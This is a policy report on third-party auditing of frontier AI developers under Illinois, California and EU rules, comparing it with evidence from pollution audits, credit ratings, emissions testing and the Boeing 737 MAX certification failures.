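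The bill originally resembled a regulatory market more closely. Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025) gives its first title as "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as its source. According to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), the regulatory organizations would have been private bodies that certified AI systems, and certification could have protected developers from liability. According to a California Assembly analysis, a later version would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding ones. The final law has neither the commission nor the protection from liability. Dropping the protection removed developers' strongest reason to take part, but it also removed the danger that a lenient certificate would deprive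 injured people of compensation.

AB 1405 regulates auditors more strictly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to review their own work or to have a business relationship that would impair their independence, although ordinary fees do not count as such a relationship. A person who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months may not work on its audit. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the developer during the audit, but they may accept one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft required a 12-month wait.

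The auditor gives its report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a warning and a chance to fix the violation. California's frontier AI law does not yet require independent audits, so the registration rule may affect few frontier audits unless the state adds a requirement like the one in Illinois.

### The European Union: outside evaluators and a public enforcer

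The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Since August 2025 these providers have had to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act itself doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator.

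That request comes from the Code of Practice on general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which providers may choose to sign. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. The developer selects the evaluators. It can skip external testing if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are so scarce, but it weakens the duty as the shortage worsens. The developer reports the results to the Commission's AI Office in a longer document on the model's risks, and the public may see only a summary.

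The AI Act lets developers that sign the code rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow formal European standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) somewhat overstates the code's effect when it says that signing and following the code gives a developer this presumption. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

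The Commission's own powers do not depend on the code. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, while Illinois's maximum for a first violation is $1 million regardless of the company's size. In early December 2026, the Commission's powers had been in force for only four months, so there was little or no record of their use.

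| | Illinois | California | EU code of practice | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The Commission, which can use its staff or appoint experts |
| **Who pays** | The developer, regardless of the result | The developer, regardless of the result | Usually the developer | The EU |
| **What the auditor checks** | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law, against industry standards where they exist | A model's systemic risks, as part of the developer's risk assessment | Compliance with the AI Act, or systemic risks |
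| **Who sees the report** | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | The developer | The developer, which reports the results to the AI Office | The Commission |
| **Sanction** | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | The auditor can lose its approval or registration | None of its own, but the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the act | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, or withdrawal of the model |
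| **When it applies** | From 2028 | Criteria for approval by 2028, registration from 2029 | Code published in July 2025 | Since August 2026 |

Of the regulators in the three jurisdictions, only the European Commission can choose a tester without the developer's agreement. It can use this power when a private evaluation seems too lenient, provided that its staff can recognise the leniency. Illinois can punish a developer much more easily for failing to get an audit than for getting a lenient one.

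### What an auditor can detect

Anyone told that a company has passed an audit also needs to know how thorough it was. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his many co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the first level, the auditor largely believes what the company tells it, while at the fourth it assumes the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could not detect |
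|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| **2. Moderate** | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs and interviews with staff | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
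| **3. High** | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| **4. Very high** | Continuous; full access for several teams, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

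Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as an early goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. The fourth level borrows from arms-control verification, and they suggest it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

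The paper also warns that an auditor can correctly assess what it examined and still be wrong about the company. It may test the model on sale and miss a more dangerous one that staff use internally. The developer may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so that customers use a different system from the one that passed. Missing an internal model would have mattered in the Hugging Face case, where an unreleased model powered most of the agents. Illinois partly guards against this by requiring frameworks to cover internal use, but an annual audit can easily miss a change made between visits. The paper calls for auditors to monitor fast-changing systems continuously and to withdraw a conclusion once the facts behind it have changed.

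They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low. *California is deciding who may verify AI* also reports that METR used $400,000 in free credits on the Hugging Face case. That amount is within the estimate for a whole first-level audit, and it covered no salaries. Staffing is also a constraint, since the authors believe that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of evaluation.

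An Illinois audit does not exactly match any one of these levels. The access it allows and its review of internal controls resemble the second, and an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure before a release. But the act does not require the auditor to repeat the company's safety tests or attack its safeguards. One auditor could comply by reading documents for three weeks, and another by questioning staff and testing models for six months. Readers will have to check the description of methods that the act requires in each report.

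Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business or influence if audits became common. Contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper, and it is less promotional than one might expect because it openly describes what the cheaper audits miss.

### Competition on leniency

When developers choose their auditors, the auditors may compete by being lenient. An auditor can test easier scenarios, accept a manager's explanation or describe a fault in milder words, all without bribery or false statements.

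A government can counter this by threatening to revoke the auditor's licence, but the risk of losing it has to outweigh the value of the client. Suppose an honest, critical report would certainly cost an auditor a client that supplies 10 percent of its revenue. If the state catches the auditor giving an undeserved pass, it loses its licence and all its revenue. Leniency is then more profitable if the chance of being caught is below 10 percent. If the client supplies half the revenue, that threshold rises to 50 percent.

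Auditors' dependence on single clients matters a great deal and will be hard to avoid with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields often treat 10 or 15 percent of annual fees from one client as the warning level, but the authors concede that AI may need a higher one. Auditor misconduct may also be unlikely to be caught in California, where AB 1405 provides for investigations after a complaint but does not require routine inspections. In Illinois, auditors have no licence that could be revoked for misconduct.

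The paper proposes several other rules on independence:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. The authors leave open what to do about indirect holdings, such as units in an index fund that owns part of the company.
- People should wait before moving from a developer to its auditor or the other way. If that would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under somebody else's lead.
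- Audit firms should keep audits strictly apart from consulting work.
- The fee must not depend on the findings.

Illinois and California have adopted the rule on fees, but the authors consider it insufficient because an auditor can still hope for next year's contract. California's waiting period applies only to people who come from the developer, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later still has a reason to please it. Illinois bans financial interests between the developer and the audit firm and requires individual auditors to disclose their conflicts, but it sets no waiting period.

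A more thorough remedy is to change who pays the auditors or who chooses them. Insurers could hire the auditors, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, since an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. Alternatively, a regulator could collect a levy from developers and use it to pay auditors. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, and could extend that charge to audit fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model because evidence on the alternatives is limited, although researchers have run experiments in other industries on who pays the auditor. They do insist that, from the third level upwards, the money come from someone other than the audited company.

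They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A similar body for AI could examine a sample of audits, repeat some of the tests and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need skilled staff, but fewer than a government that ran every test.

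### Developers' support and how critics explain it

Many leading developers have accepted this kind of regulation, and some have asked for it. Most of the large Western developers signed the EU code, though Meta did not. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, which supplied much of the wording of the Illinois law. Because developers are competing with each other, they have a sincere reason to want rules that bind them all.

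In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to capture the regulators by spreading fear and said that the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. The audit duty in Illinois gives this charge little support, because it exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information about it and report critical incidents, but neither should cost much.

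A more plausible suspicion is that developers prefer these laws to stricter ones. Under the Illinois act, a developer chooses its auditor, writes most of the standard and redacts the report, and can then tell customers and courts that it has passed an independent audit. That could be worth more to the company than the audit costs, and it could make a law that uses government testers seem unnecessary. This doesn't show that the audits will be worthless, since a company that welcomes a mild audit may still dislike what the auditor finds.

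Business groups have also been divided. The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to a Citizen Portal summary of the hearing, its witness called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would encourage poor audits. Brundage and colleagues also report that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, but they want to develop the criteria by carrying out audits, whereas the chamber saw the lack of standards as a reason to wait. The final version of AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

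Developers have also tried to get compliance with one set of rules accepted under others. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or agreed to work with a federal body such as CAISI. Illinois accepted a limited version of this. A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if the federal document requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. If the developer fails to meet the federal requirements, Illinois can penalise it under the state act. The voluntary White House accord probably would not qualify, since it requires much less of auditors.

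## Experiments on auditors paid by the firms they check

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Four economists and the state's pollution regulator tested what happens when factories can no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment provides the best causal evidence on the arrangement that Illinois has adopted for AI, in which a company picks and pays its own auditor. A random draw decided which factories came under the new rules, so other differences between the factories are unlikely to explain the results.

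### The old audit system in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring annual audits of factories that could cause heavy pollution. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system's safeguards were much like some of those proposed for AI auditors. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

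These safeguards achieved little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the results. Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the economists that the system produced unreliable information, and the board gave most reports only a cursory review.

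### The new rules

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private auditor. For 240 of them nothing changed. The other 233 came under new rules:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without warning the plants, usually within a couple of weeks.
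- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat measurements served as the estimate of true emissions. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not know their readings could be checked. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups.

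Under the old rules, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, and 7 percent were over it. Of the repeat measurements, only 19 percent fell in that range and 59 percent were over the limit. This gap does not by itself prove dishonesty, because plants knew when the auditor would come and could run their filters harder that day. But even then, honest readings would be unlikely to cluster so closely below the limit.

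### Effects on reports and pollution

Across all the pollutants, the new rules removed most of the false reports of compliance.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Many of the same firms worked under both sets of rules, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the repeat measurements, the difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

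Pollution itself also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that plants cleaned up where an accurate report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was under one and a half times the limit.

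The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The authors found other evidence that these high readings were genuine. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as engineering colleges starting to collude with the auditors they check.

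The regulator was convinced enough to issue guidelines in 2015 that require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented their readings, but experts who try to be honest can also favour a client. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders' risk with two standard tools. All scored the same four case files, according to Big Think. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

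Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference between the two groups' average scores for an offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution's side rated that offender as more dangerous than about 80 percent of the experts on the defence's side did.

The deception was necessary because lawyers in real cases look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. A difference between the two sides' experts in court could come entirely from that selection. No lawyer chose the experts in the experiment, and the bias still appeared.

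The experiment compared the two sides with each other, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The 0.85 figure is the largest effect, and the authors claim a bias only among some experts. The design also cannot separate unconscious sympathy for the client from the hope of more work.

After the study, the researchers sent the participants their scores to compare with others'. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the participants still did not see themselves as biased. This is a problem for rules that ask AI assessors to disclose conflicts of interest or promise impartiality, because an assessor can make that promise sincerely and still be biased.

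### Garages that compete for customers

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages compete in other ways, such as offering an easy pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. They found that an owner whose car had failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Losing that customer is expensive because annual service and repairs can cost more than $2,000, while the test costs $11 or about $27, depending on the region.

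A garage's pass rate was 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, this amounts to roughly one extra pass for every 80 failures. The effect was stronger among new garages, which had few regular customers.

The strongest sign of cheating comes from a difference in the test rules. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several indicators, which are ready again only after substantial driving. The test allowed two unready indicators in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so the trick was easier with the older ones. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate for older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer cars. A small change in the rules seems to have removed most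 of the leniency that competition produced.

The study has two main weaknesses. Nobody retested the cars, so the authors had to infer leniency from the pass rates. They also could not assign competitors at random. To check their explanation, they looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. The pass rate at these stations did not rise with more neighbours, which supports the explanation. But it fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbour, a much larger change than at ordinary garages, so crowded areas may differ in ways that the study does not capture.

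The evidence from the garages is a reason not to expect a larger market for AI audits to solve the problem. If many more firms offered audits, each would depend less on a single developer, but a developer could also replace a strict auditor more easily.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between the two dates to study corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978.

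Before S&P's change, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Afterwards the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings rose. The average increase was about 20 percent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This reduced an issuer's interest costs by an average of $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

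Comparing the same bonds at both agencies rules out a general improvement in bonds as the cause of S&P's higher ratings. But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. On this view, S&P's new ratings were higher because they were better informed. An issuer that pays for a rating may also share more about its business. AI assessors face a similar trade-off when a developer gives an assessor it chose better access than it would give an assessor it didn't choose.

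Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants who rated companies on behalf of paying investors skewed their ratings towards what those investors wanted. Scrutiny from sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced the bias. Donors or governments that pay AI assessors could influence the results in the same way.

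### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform depended on repeat measurements against a fixed limit. Some AI tests allow the same kind of check. If a developer or an assessor reports a benchmark score, a second team with the same version of the model can run the benchmark again. The rerun would expose an invented score as clearly as a repeat measurement exposes an invented pollution reading.

It is much harder to check whether a team missed a dangerous ability. If a second team finds the ability, the first team's report was wrong, but if the second team also finds nothing, the model may be safe or both teams may have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest and skilled team has a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden ability. If the first team is honest, there is a 24 percent chance (0.6 × 0.4) that it misses the ability and the second team finds it. If the first team always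 reports nothing to please the developer, the second team has a 40 percent chance of exposing it. A regulator that punished every exposed miss would therefore punish honest assessors more than half as often as dishonest ones.

Paying assessors for agreement with a second team could make the tests worse. An assessor would do best to use the methods it expected the other team to use, and would have little reason to look for a danger nobody had thought of. The two teams could then agree because they had made the same mistake.

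Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that suggests a partial solution. The person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and then checks whether the inspector reports the change. A regulator could similarly train a known fault into a test model, give it to assessors among ordinary models, and catch any assessor that overlooked or concealed the fault. This would work only if assessors could not recognise the altered model, and an assessor that reported planted faults might still fail to report natural ones.

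Random assignment is also harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it needed. Frontier AI has few qualified assessors, and they have different specialities. If OpenAI's four embedded assessors were assigned at random, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, could end up reviewing monitoring records that METR is better able to interpret.

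But a lottery may not be essential, since its main effect in Gujarat was to stop plants from choosing or dismissing their auditors. A public body could stop AI developers from doing the same by appointing the best-qualified assessor itself. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would with a frontier developer. This approach would depend on the public body being impartial.

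The economists introduced the Gujarat changes as a package because the sample was too small to test them separately, so no one can say how much each contributed. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution levels in auditors' reports under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors who had recently faced a repeat measurement also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules. These findings give some indication of the separate effects, but they are weaker than the overall result because neither comparison was randomized.

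The researchers expect the changes to work best together. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors can compete by being lenient. If auditors receive more money but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and report as before. AI audits so far include only parts of the package. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but still needs an invitation from the developer, and Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result but let developers choose their auditors. Neither state requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that either state's rules will produce honest audits.

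The size of the improvement is unlikely to carry over either. Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements, so the reform had much false reporting to remove. Nobody has shown anything comparable among AI assessors, who also have reputations to protect in a small field. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but add that recent American history shows even a very concentrated market cannot reliably ensure honest reporting without regulation.

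More truthful reports may also do little for safety if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's worst polluters faced closure, but AI developers rarely face anything similar and seldom document a response to outsiders' findings.

### Evidence on developers' own staff

Three of the four studies concern only hired outsiders. In Gujarat, private firms audited the plants under both sets of rules, and no plant reported its own measurements instead of an auditor's. The experiment therefore cannot show that outsiders are more truthful than a company's own staff. It also does not show that officials make better testers than private firms, because the regulator changed the rules but did not take over the measurements. The garages and rating agencies feared losing customers to competitors, a pressure that an employee testing a model does not face directly.

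The forensic experiment is more relevant to developers' staff, although its participants were also outsiders. Its experts favoured a client they had only just started working for. An employee has closer ties to the company, including a salary, colleagues and often shares, and could plausibly favour it at least as much without intending to. However, the experiment did not study employees, and those who care about safety may also feel loyal to that goal.

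Research on car manufacturers addresses the pressure on developers more directly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by a manufacturer's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran, so the researchers used emissions data that did not come from laboratory tests. Their result fits the argument that developers cut corners when they race each other, but the researchers statistically modeled existing data rather than running an experiment. Deliberate fraud by a car company is also a poor guide to how often AI developers overlook a danger in good faith.

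Repeat measurement would be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to apply to self-evaluation. Developers, who have better access and knowledge, could keep running their own tests while outsiders repeated a random fifth of them on the same model versions. This would expose invented or selectively reported scores, but not a dangerous ability that neither the developer's tests nor the repeats brought out.

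## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft manufacturers do most of the checking of their own designs, but the employees who do it act as representatives of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This arrangement, called delegation, places company staff under a legal duty to the government that testers at AI developers do not have. It still failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

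### How delegation works

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets the FAA's safety rules. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show through analyses and tests that its design complies with the rules. The FAA must then examine this evidence and find that the design complies, but American law lets it delegate that finding to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own employees.

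The fullest official account of the system and its failure is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It notes that the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years and that regulators in other countries also delegate, to make use of manufacturers' detailed knowledge of their products. The FAA has relied more on that knowledge as aircraft have become more complex. It also has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends delegation, estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities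 for their own aircraft.

The FAA writes the standards, decides which tasks to delegate, supervises the work and issues the type certificate. It is supposed to delegate certification work on well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved with safety-critical or novel ones.

Until 2005 the FAA itself appointed the authorised employees, who were individual engineers, each with a contact at the agency. That year it introduced a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, under which an experienced manufacturer appoints and manages them, and its managers pass most questions on to the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

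Boeing had about 1,500 authorised employees. The FAA office that supervised them had 42 to 45 staff, including about 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 60 or so authorised employees. The FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The House committee took these counts from a timeline by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2020), the watchdog for the FAA's parent department.

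### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. It put larger engines on a design from 1967. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

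A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The danger depended on how quickly the pilots recognised and corrected the problem. Federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds.

This assumption mattered because aviation regulators set stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. Under standard guidance, a "major" failure, which makes the crew's work considerably harder, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, is about once in a billion hours. If a hypothetical sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, a system that relies on it alone meets the limit for a major failure but misses the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, both must fail in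 the same hour, which happens about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵). Whether a single sensor was acceptable therefore depended partly on a difference of a few seconds in how quickly pilots reacted.

Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption as early as 2012, when one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". This was a good reason to test more pilots, though one slow response does not show how most would react. The House committee found that several authorised employees knew of the result between 2015 and 2018 and that none told the FAA, although no rule required them to.

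More than two years before the first crash, Boeing employees also asked about two other weaknesses in MCAS, both of which later contributed to the crashes. In 2015 an authorised employee asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, an authorised employee asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that repeated activation violated no real requirement and made minor adjustments. The FAA did not hear about either concern.

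### What the FAA knew

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. According to an email summarising their meeting, emphasising a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". The programme aimed partly to spare airlines the cost of training their 737 pilots in a simulator. An authorised employee agreed to the plan.

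On 30 March 2016, the managers of the 737 MAX programme approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Three FAA offices needed to know about the redesign:

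| FAA office | Its job | What it knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervising Boeing's authorised employees | Nothing until after the first crash, because Boeing did not notify it |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Setting requirements for pilot training | Nothing until after the first crash, although it approved the change to the manual |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Taking part in test flights | Its staff knew, because the redesign affected their tests, but they did not tell the other offices |

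An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had originally kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The panel thought that FAA specialists with full details of MCAS would probably have noticed that it could overpower the aircraft's other controls.

On both fatal flights, false readings from one sensor set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on a flight the day before. The crew on that flight survived because a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them which switches to use.

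Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) quotes Boeing as saying it had "learned many hard lessons". But Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a letter to the House committee, it said its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about the system by name and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not conceal the system's existence from regulators, but says the company played down MCAS's importance and concealed the system from pilots.

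*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published by the DOT Office of Inspector General in February 2021, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An audit that checked only whether the process had been followed could therefore have passed the 737 MAX.

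### Surveys on undue pressure

Boeing surveyed its authorised employees in 2016, while certification of the 737 MAX was at its busiest. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had known of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The percentages may be too high if people with complaints were more likely to answer, or too low if frightened employees stayed silent. They also don't show how many people changed a safety finding because of the pressure.

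The FAA's own staff reported pressure from industry too. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation conducted a survey for the FAA, inviting all 7,147 members of the agency's aviation safety organisation. Of these, 1,814 (25 percent) replied. Forty-three percent of respondents thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 49 percent thought it would not address safety concerns. Among respondents in the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent said external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. However, 69 percent of all respondents felt comfortable reporting safety issues.

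The low response rate makes these percentages uncertain, and the survey took place while the 737 MAX was grounded and criticism of the agency was at its height. But even if everyone who did not reply was satisfied with the delegation of work, about 780 people, or 11 percent of the whole organisation, were not.

There is more direct evidence that the regulator gave way to Boeing. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, once over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787, a larger airliner. Staff of the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee investigated the FAA separately for 20 months and concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests after the crashes, while deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again,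 and they covered the same assumption about pilots' reactions that had already failed. If the Senate staff are right, putting officials in charge of a test does not by itself keep the manufacturer from influencing it.

### Changes since the crashes

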